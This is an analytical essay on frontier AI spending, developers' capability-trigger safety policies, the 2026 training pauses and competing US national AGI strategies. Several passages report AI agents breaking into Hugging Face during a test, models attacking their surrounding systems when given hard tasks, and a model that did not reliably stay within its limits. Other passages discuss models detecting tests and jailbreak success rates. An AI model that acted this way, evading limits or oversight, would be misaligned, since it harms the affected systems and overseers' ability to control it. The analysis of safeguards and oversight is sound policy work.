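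Investors think growth will continue. *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the IPO valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The company can therefore still raise money, which makes bankruptcy less likely for now. But the high valuation doesn't guarantee growth, since investors also paid high prices for internet companies in 1999.

The spending could also be a bubble even if the forecasts of AI's abilities are right. Zuckerberg mentioned the railways as a precedent, and many railway investors lost their money on lines that people used for a century. AI chips don't last nearly that long. If demand arrives five years late, the buildings and power connections will still be useful, but their owners will have to buy new chips, and the companies that signed the original leases may no longer exist.

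### Limits on what anyone can build

Companies can't always get the capacity they are willing to pay for. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic couldn't have ordered $10 trillion of compute for mid-2027 because the world couldn't produce that much. Taiwan makes most of the cutting-edge chips, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that AI processors need. A memory shortage can delay a data centre even when the processors are ready.

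Electricity may be a tighter limit. Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that the figure was tripling each year, which would take it to roughly 300 gigawatts in 2029. Running constantly, 300 gigawatts of capacity would use well over half as much electricity as the United States does now. Anthropic warned investors that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay its power connections. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users.

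Shortages make a glut less likely because companies can't build everything they have planned. But shortages also push buyers to commit earlier and for longer, with even less information about demand. A developer can also end up with idle chips during a boom if the chips arrive before the electricity to run them.

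## AI developers' commitments tied to capabilities instead of dates

AI developers order computing power years ahead for delivery on fixed dates, but they mostly tie safety measures to capability triggers instead of dates. A capability trigger is an ability that, once tests show an AI system has it, requires the developer to take an agreed measure. For example, a company can promise to add safeguards to any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, without knowing whether it will train such a model in 2026 or 2036.

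Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The promises were fairly easy to keep until 2026, because models were well short of the most demanding thresholds.

### How a trigger works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI defines two levels of ability in each area, High and Critical. The table shows the levels for cyberattacks. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about yet, so no fix exists.

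| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit useful flaws automatically | Protect the model during development and add safeguards before release |
| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards |

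OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals. It can then run slower checks, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. An internal committee then recommends whether to treat the model as High or Critical and whether the safeguards are sufficient, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

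Most large developers have similar commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a feature that company policies tend to share. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the thresholds differ substantially between developers and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Each developer also decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold, even though it wants to sell that model.

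The company also decides whether the safeguards work. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it has to be.

OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk.

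### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to group its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and required a higher level once a model passed a threshold. In 2024 it described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In May 2025 it activated the third level, ASL-3, mainly to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. The ASL-3 safeguards included classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

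Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and dropped the general pledge. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to meeting its recommendations for the industry on its own.

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. A model roughly qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because of automated research. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't matched. Otherwise it "would strongly consider pausing".

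Unclear test results were one reason for the change. In a post about the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but it mostly hadn't. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, may be impossible for one company alone.

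Anthropic argues more broadly that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of AI development. This worry is reasonable, but the old pledge was valuable largely because it didn't depend on what rivals did. A company that withdraws a promise before it becomes hard to keep also makes its next promise less credible. Anthropic answers that it would have been worse to keep the pledge but define the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply. It deserves some credit for making the change openly, but the new commitment is weaker.

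The new promise to delay also makes Anthropic rely on forecasts again, because it has to judge whether a competitor will "soon" have a similar model. While Anthropic and OpenAI remain this close in capability, Anthropic may never have clear evidence that no competitor will.

The threshold has been hard to define, and Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April and again in July 2026. In its example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Since July, Anthropic has made clear that the doubling test isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress constant. That makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration, but AI could be doing most of the work on its own successors without meeting the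 test.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's trigger for cyberattack capability worked well once and then less well. In the safety documentation for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI predicted that its models would cross the High threshold for this capability "in the near future". It treated the next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High at its launch on 5 February 2026, although the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI could be this cautious and still release the model because it had the safeguards ready.

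Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, making it the first model the company had placed there.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known software flaws. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days). In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

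OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the announcement, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports. The company had concluded that its new safeguards were sufficient.

Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is debatable. The framework called for halting further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for a Critical model, but in August OpenAI paused only the Astra work that didn't meet its new security controls. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but two weeks before the designation it was still promising to do so. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the framework dated from 2023.

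OpenAI had set and tested new safeguards by the time it designated Astra as Critical. But although it had known for years that it would need them, it worked out many of the details in a few weeks, when it already had the model.

The safeguards are also imperfect. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other monitoring would have to catch the rest. In another test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI designed and graded the test itself, and Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect when someone is testing them.

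### The 2026 pauses

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models. Both companies stopped some of their work, much of it reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

| Company | Work stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
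| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced its pause. OpenAI's 11-day stop followed another security incident on 20 September, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家.

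OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the pauses brought "great cost and delays" to research, and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. Amelia Glaese, a research and safety executive at OpenAI, set a condition for restarting work instead of a date. She told reporters that teams would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

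Both companies paused voluntarily within six months of Anthropic dropping its pledge in February, which Transformer had covered under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". They did so mostly because of a security incident. The July break-in happened during a test, and OpenAI didn't then monitor every test and training run in which a model could use tools. Fortune (2026) reports that the company didn't know about the break-in until a week later. OpenAI had concentrated its safeguards on release and on large-scale use by its own staff, but a model can do harm while its developer is still finding out what it can do.

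The shelved release is better evidence that the approach can work. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back. A model with Astra's hacking abilities is too dangerous to sell unless it can be trusted to respect limits. OpenAI therefore stopped because a safeguard was missing, as a capability trigger requires. Still, it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and withholding an improved version costs a company much less than withholding its only competitive product.

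### Why a trigger still needs a forecast

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) commits the company to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect" against catastrophic risks. Forecasting is needed because testing and building safeguards take time. If a company starts building safeguards only once a model is dangerous, it has to stop work or continue without protection.

It can avoid this by setting the trigger below the dangerous level, but then it has to know how fast models are improving. Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours. The table shows when the trigger would have to go off at two of the growth rates estimated for METR's time horizons.

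| Time needed for testing and safeguards | Trigger if ability doubles every 4.2 months | Trigger if it doubles every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 37 hours | 52 hours |
| 12 months | 14 hours | 27 hours |
| 18 months | 5 hours | 14 hours |

A company that needs a year to prepare its safeguards and expects the slower rate would set its trigger at 27 hours. If the faster rate proved correct, the model would become dangerous after about eight months, four months before the safeguards were ready. A lower trigger would avoid this but would burden models that are still harmless.

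Anthropic tried to build this kind of margin into its first policy with a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 it dropped the requirement because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise number. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing left its teams too little time to improve the tests. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every 4.2 months, it grows about 2.7 times in six months.

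OpenAI's prediction about the High threshold was useful because the company acted on it. Its planning for the Critical threshold was less successful. Some preparations also have long lead times. For example, if monitoring takes a fifth as much compute as the work being monitored, the company has to reserve that compute when it reserves compute for the work.

Another approach is to make stopping the default. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. Under a capability trigger, work continues until a test finds a problem, whereas a developer that needs a safety case has to stop when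 it can't make a convincing argument, even if nobody predicted the particular danger.

OpenAI has since moved in this direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Models are now trained without live internet access, and the company accepts that its requirements slow down releases. But it treats full safety cases as a goal, and it still judges most of the evidence itself.

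### Research goals with dates

OpenAI does set dates for some capabilities it wants to build. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had met its goal for that month, an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged its success by its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

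OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its safety framework classes fully automated AI research as Critical and calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards. If the automated researcher is as capable as its name suggests, OpenAI has in effect set a target date for reaching that threshold. This at least gives its safety teams a deadline, and they would have more time if the researcher were delayed.

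In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervise that work. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, which might share a bias in Claude's favour.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes an outside experiment in which agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. Two cases don't prove much, and newer models may do better, but they suggest that completing research tasks is easier for AI than producing research that specialists accept. If so, a company could automate a large share of its research tasks well before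 it automates the research itself.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals, so some people in the industry want all developers to slow down together. A July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", was one attempt to gain time. Dario Amodei made another on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that AI's improvement of itself "is starting to happen across the industry".

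Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

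Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what its competitors are doing, which it currently has to judge largely from what they choose to publish. Evaluators working inside several companies could confirm that each one has the safeguards it claims. The outside auditors in the White House Accord, by contrast, report to each company's own board.

Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the call for a common slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that he cited Meta's own delay and implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. Competitors also have reason to distrust the proposal, because a common pace would help preserve the position of whoever is ahead when it starts, and Anthropic and OpenAI are among the leaders.

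The American government was no more receptive. Axios reported in mid-September that Donald Trump had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He later vowed never to "stifle" the technology. Without government support, Amodei's second and third proposals have little chance, because a developer that refuses to slow down faces no penalty.

Zuckerberg is right that a company can delay a dangerous model without waiting for the others, but the delay protects people only from that company's model. It doesn't give a hospital more time to fix its software before another developer releases something similar. The hospital could get that time if all developers slowed down together, though the slowdown would have to last much longer than the pauses of 2026. A few weeks were enough for OpenAI to improve its training environments, but government preparations can take years.

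## Proposed national strategies for an unknown arrival date

A national strategy may have to last for decades, whereas AI companies can stop work for a few weeks and start again. Since late 2024, an American commission and several groups of researchers have proposed strategies for the United States. The strategies differ mainly in their assumptions about how AGI will arrive and whether the first country to build it would keep its lead.

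### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a government-funded race to AGI. It proposed modeling the effort on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

The proposal makes the most sense if even a short lead would last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI starts improving itself quickly. Dario Amodei has imagined an "eternal 1991", in which America and its allies stay as dominant as they were after the Soviet Union collapsed. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* calls that vision a mirage.

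A government AI project would mainly add secrecy, protection against theft and control over who uses the result, since AI developers do not lack money. The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's prices, and four American technology companies planned to spend roughly 24 times that on buildings and equipment in 2026 alone.

The most serious objection is that the project could provoke a race with China. If Washington announced that it wanted lasting dominance, China would have good reason to speed up, steal the technology or attack the data centres. Supporters can reply that China may do all this anyway, so the United States is safer in the lead. But that reply holds only if China is already racing, and its published plans are mostly about spreading AI through the economy.

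### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that if a country tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals will attack the project before it succeeds. They would have reason to do so because everyone would be in danger if the country lost control of the superintelligence, and its rivals would be at its mercy if it kept control. They might secretly corrupt a training run or bomb a data centre. By this argument, a government that expects such attacks shouldn't try for a monopoly.

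*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence in which states sabotage a rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep sabotage from turning into war, the paper proposes that governments explain in advance how they would respond to different provocations, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them. It also recommends keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and making more chips at home.

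Nuclear deterrence works because a government that holds back survives. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a formula. Let V be the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation, I the cost of the attempt and π the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. Striking first is worthwhile only if V is greater than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. If a first strike had a 50% chance of disarming the enemy, winning would have to be worth 1,020 to justify it. If the chance were 10%, winning would have to be worth 9,100. Weapons that can survive a first strike lower this chance, so they make striking much less attractive.

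In the same model, holding back from the AGI race isn't safe. A country that lets its rival finish first gets almost nothing if the rival controls its AGI, and is ruined along with the rival if it doesn't. Both countries therefore have a reason to rush, even to launch an unsafe system first, as the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to solve this by using sabotage to punish a country before it finishes building AGI, so their plan depends on whether sabotage works.

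Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects, would work. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other country without using nuclear weapons. He sees no obvious point at which to attack, and thinks intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. Each government would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia". He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike.

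Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is relatively easy, and a hacker can ruin a training run without hitting hundreds of targets. This makes covert sabotage a more believable threat than a missile strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising because it would slow both sides, but warns that developers may learn to protect themselves from hackers and spies. Governments would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, which would be far more dangerous.

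### Riding out the transition

Mazarr proposes a different approach, Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, keep investing in AI so that it doesn't fall far behind, and protect its infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single breakthrough would let one country dominate the rest.

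Frelinger and Mueller (2026) made a similar proposal for RAND in April, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy isn't meant to win the race or slow it down. In a RAND podcast (2026), they compared the transition to shooting the rapids on an unmapped river, where the government has little control over the current and must concentrate on keeping the boat upright.

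The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, American and Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack could disarm them. By the late 1960s, both countries had weapons that would survive such an attack, so their leaders had more time to decide what to do in a crisis.

Rideout would fail if AGI gave its first owner a power that nobody else could withstand. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a country whose AI automates AI research could use its growing lead to interfere with rivals' projects and build new kinds of weapons. Rideout also does little to stop a company from losing control of its own AI, because it doesn't limit the pace of development.

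Frelinger and Mueller reply that the transition may be much longer and more uneven than people who expect a single winner think. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that success in a long contest depends on the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. On this view, resilience helps a country compete as well as survive. But both replies assume a long contest.

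Even a slow AI transition could leave one country permanently ahead. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes early gains that fade from gains that reinforce themselves, and finds that self-reinforcing gains don't require an intelligence explosion. However, the model covers only the income gap between two blocs and leaves out military power and alliances.

### Keeping options open

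RAND published another proposal, Freedom of Action, in September 2026. *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path* (Chessen, 2026) divides existing ideas into seven types, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) described six. Chessen argues that each of his seven types relies on unresolved assumptions and could fail in its own way. He wants the United States to build its advantage without committing so early or so late that it loses its other options.

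The danger is that a government can always find a reason to keep its options open a little longer. Chessen's warning against committing too late partly addresses this, but a government also needs to make its options quicker to use.

Suppose a safeguard takes four years to build, but spending a little now on designs, permits and supply contracts would cut the remaining work to two years. The government could then wait until the end of 2028 and still finish by the end of 2030, just as it would if it started the full project at the end of 2026. Under the illustrative probabilities used earlier, the chance that AGI arrives before the safeguard is finished is 35% either way. Waiting gives the government two more years of evidence before it pays for most of the work, but it has to decide by the end of 2028 and needs someone with the authority to do so.

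### If AGI comes soon, late or gradually

| Strategy | What it assumes about a lead | AGI in two years | AGI in fifteen years | Gradual arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | It lasts | Project has barely started | Long emergency, perhaps with the wrong technology | No finishing line |
| Deterrence | It lasts unless rivals intervene | Threats without agreed rules | Time to agree rules, but more chances for error | No clear moment to attack |
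| Rideout | Others can survive it | Only quick defences are ready | Time to build strong defences | Best fit |
| Freedom of Action | Nobody knows yet | Little time to choose | Time to learn before choosing | Easy to wait too long |

A Manhattan Project could slow the United States down if AGI is two years away. Officials would spend much of that time on laws, hiring and secure buildings, while taking researchers away from companies that were already close to building it. If AGI is fifteen years away, the project could repeat the mistake of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent years on expert systems that never scaled.

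The risks of deterrence accumulate over time. If the chance that one side mistakenly attacks the other is 2% a year, it is about 4% over two years and about 26% over fifteen. Better communication could lower the annual risk, and an accidental attack on a data centre might not start a war. Even so, it may be reckless to rely on deterrence permanently, even if the risk is tolerable during a short emergency.

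### A game of mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to examine why the United States and China might sabotage each other even though both would do better by cooperating. Its first model is a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

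The numbers below are invented to show the logic. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is better for the United States in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs. Both therefore sabotage and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

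Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate. With the payoffs above, a threat to answer one act of sabotage with permanent sabotage would keep the peace if each round had at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. But the threat is weaker if a breakthrough could end the game, which is more likely when AGI is close. It also fails if a country can't tell who sabotaged it.

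Root's last model includes risks that both countries share, such as misuse and loss of control, and he finds that these could make cooperation possible. Suppose a catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by 30, and each country that chooses sabotage makes a catastrophe 5 percentage points more likely, perhaps because laboratories under attack become secretive and careless. Each country that chooses sabotage then lowers both countries' expected payoffs by 1.5.

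| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| United States sabotages | 2.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperation is now better for each country whatever the other does. But if each saboteur raises the risk by only 2 points, the loss is 0.6 and sabotage is still the better choice. The better choice changes at about 3.3 points, and nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe that precisely. The two governments may also disagree about the risk, and a country that fears catastrophe can't count on cooperation from a rival that doesn't.

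The original dilemma also depends on the chosen payoffs. If the payoff for sabotaging a cooperative rival were 2 instead of 4, mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium in the first table too, although mutual sabotage would remain one. Analysts can use game theory to work out what follows from a government's beliefs about AGI, but they need other evidence to judge whether those beliefs are true.

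The results of other models also depend heavily on their assumptions. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. Acceleration is more likely when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk; otherwise, cooperation is more stable. Abraham et al. assume that exactly one country will build AGI and that governments can always speed up its development. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that governments have that much control.

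In the main version of the game in the forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, pausing is the only equilibrium if catastrophe is certain. If the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, a high risk is enough to make pausing the only equilibrium. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium.

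### Rehearsing the day after AGI

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, an exercise in RAND's "Day After AGI" series. Participants advised the American president in a simulated crisis, with someone playing the national security adviser.

In the first turn, they learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asked for government help because it had crossed a threshold it claimed was AGI.

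Participants had to judge whether either claim was believable, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. Many favoured investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving the laboratories access to classified data. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Participants more worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

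The exercise helps identify what officials would need to know. Microsoft and OpenAI had trouble deciding who should judge a claim of AGI, and the president's advisers would face the same problem with less time. But the exercise can't show whether China could build AGI in a year, because the designers wrote that into the scenario. It also can't show how Beijing would respond to the advice. Participants knew that nobody would suffer if they were wrong, so they may have been bolder than they would be in office.

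### Three unknowns and eight futures

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, examines what would make each strategy sensible. Jake Sullivan was national security adviser when the United States introduced its chip controls. He and Tal Feldman consider three questions: whether AI reaches superintelligence or stays limited and uneven, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

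| | China races | China doesn't race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | Possible Manhattan Project and the strictest export controls | Protect the lead and slow down for safety |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Keep pace while strengthening defences | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| Limited AI, hard to copy | Long research contest and early sales abroad | Comfortable lead, with time for safety |
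| Limited AI, easy to copy | Race to spread American AI abroad | Compete mainly through deployment, as with 5G |

Sullivan and Feldman suggest a new Manhattan Project in only one of the eight worlds, and there they say only that Washington might have to consider it. The small gap between Chinese and American models and Beijing's focus on deployment are both evidence against that world, though either could change. Sullivan and Feldman also expect that China would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence, so the answer to one question may determine the answer to another.

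One proposed strategy is for the government to choose the scenario it thinks most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how much harm the policy would do in the others. Officials would favour policies that work in several scenarios or that they can reverse. They would also prepare a plan for each scenario, while intelligence agencies watch for signs of which one is approaching.

This is a good way to find out what people in a policy argument are assuming, but none of the three questions is about when superintelligence will arrive. If it arrived in 2028, China would be short of chips, while by 2040 China might have plenty. Someone must also still judge which world is most likely, whereas the regret table discussed earlier can compare policies without probabilities.

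### Which preparations depend on timing

Sarma and colleagues do ask when. In April 2026 they advised governments to separate no-regret measures from those that suit only a particular timeline.

| Measure | Timeline it suits | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts, model testing and progress tracking | Any | Now |
| Research, training and computing infrastructure | Any | Continuously |
| Forums for international coordination | Any | Now |
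| Strict near-term safety rules | Short | Now, with a date for review |
| Waiting to see how AI affects jobs | Long | When the effects appear |

One proposal is to base security policy on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be far worse than building test facilities too early. Governments would also reassess their assumptions after certain events, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks alone or automating more than half of AI research. The response to these events would not be automatic, since AI has already passed several supposedly dramatic milestones without much change in policy.

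Some measures look useful on any timeline, but their value depends on the wider strategy. Frelinger and Mueller would make data centres harder to disrupt, and Mazarr would hide and disperse them. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to see inside data centres and be able to disable them. Hardening data centres would therefore support stability under Frelinger and Mueller's strategy but threaten it under that of Hendrycks and colleagues. All these strategies would benefit from better knowledge of rivals' progress.

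### Does preparing too little cost more?

A common argument for planning around early AGI is that preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) note that national security leaders rarely get to choose their crises. If AGI came in the early 2030s and the government wasn't ready, the harm could be severe. If it came in 2050, the government would merely have paid early for experts and monitoring that it could use anyway.

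That argument is convincing for cheap measures with other uses, but much less so for measures that create dangers of their own. Suppose being late would do 100 units of harm, and a crash programme reduces the chance of being late by 15 percentage points. The programme then prevents 15 units of harm on average. If it also raises the chance of a war that would do 1,000 units of harm by two percentage points, it adds 20 units on average. The net effect is 5 more units of expected harm, not counting the cost of the programme itself.

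The argument from the asymmetry between early and late preparation can also justify opposite policies. Someone who most fears Chinese dominance can use it to demand a faster race, while someone who most fears losing control of AI can use it to demand a halt. They disagree about which disaster is more likely or worse, and the argument doesn't resolve that disagreement.

Preparing early does not guarantee being ready, and crediting a measure with preventing damage would be wrong in the cases where it comes too late.

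Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some AI company leaders expect. They therefore argue for starting immediately with what a government can do quickly. For example, a government can decide within weeks who would lead the response to an AI crisis, while training a generation of engineers would take until after 2028.
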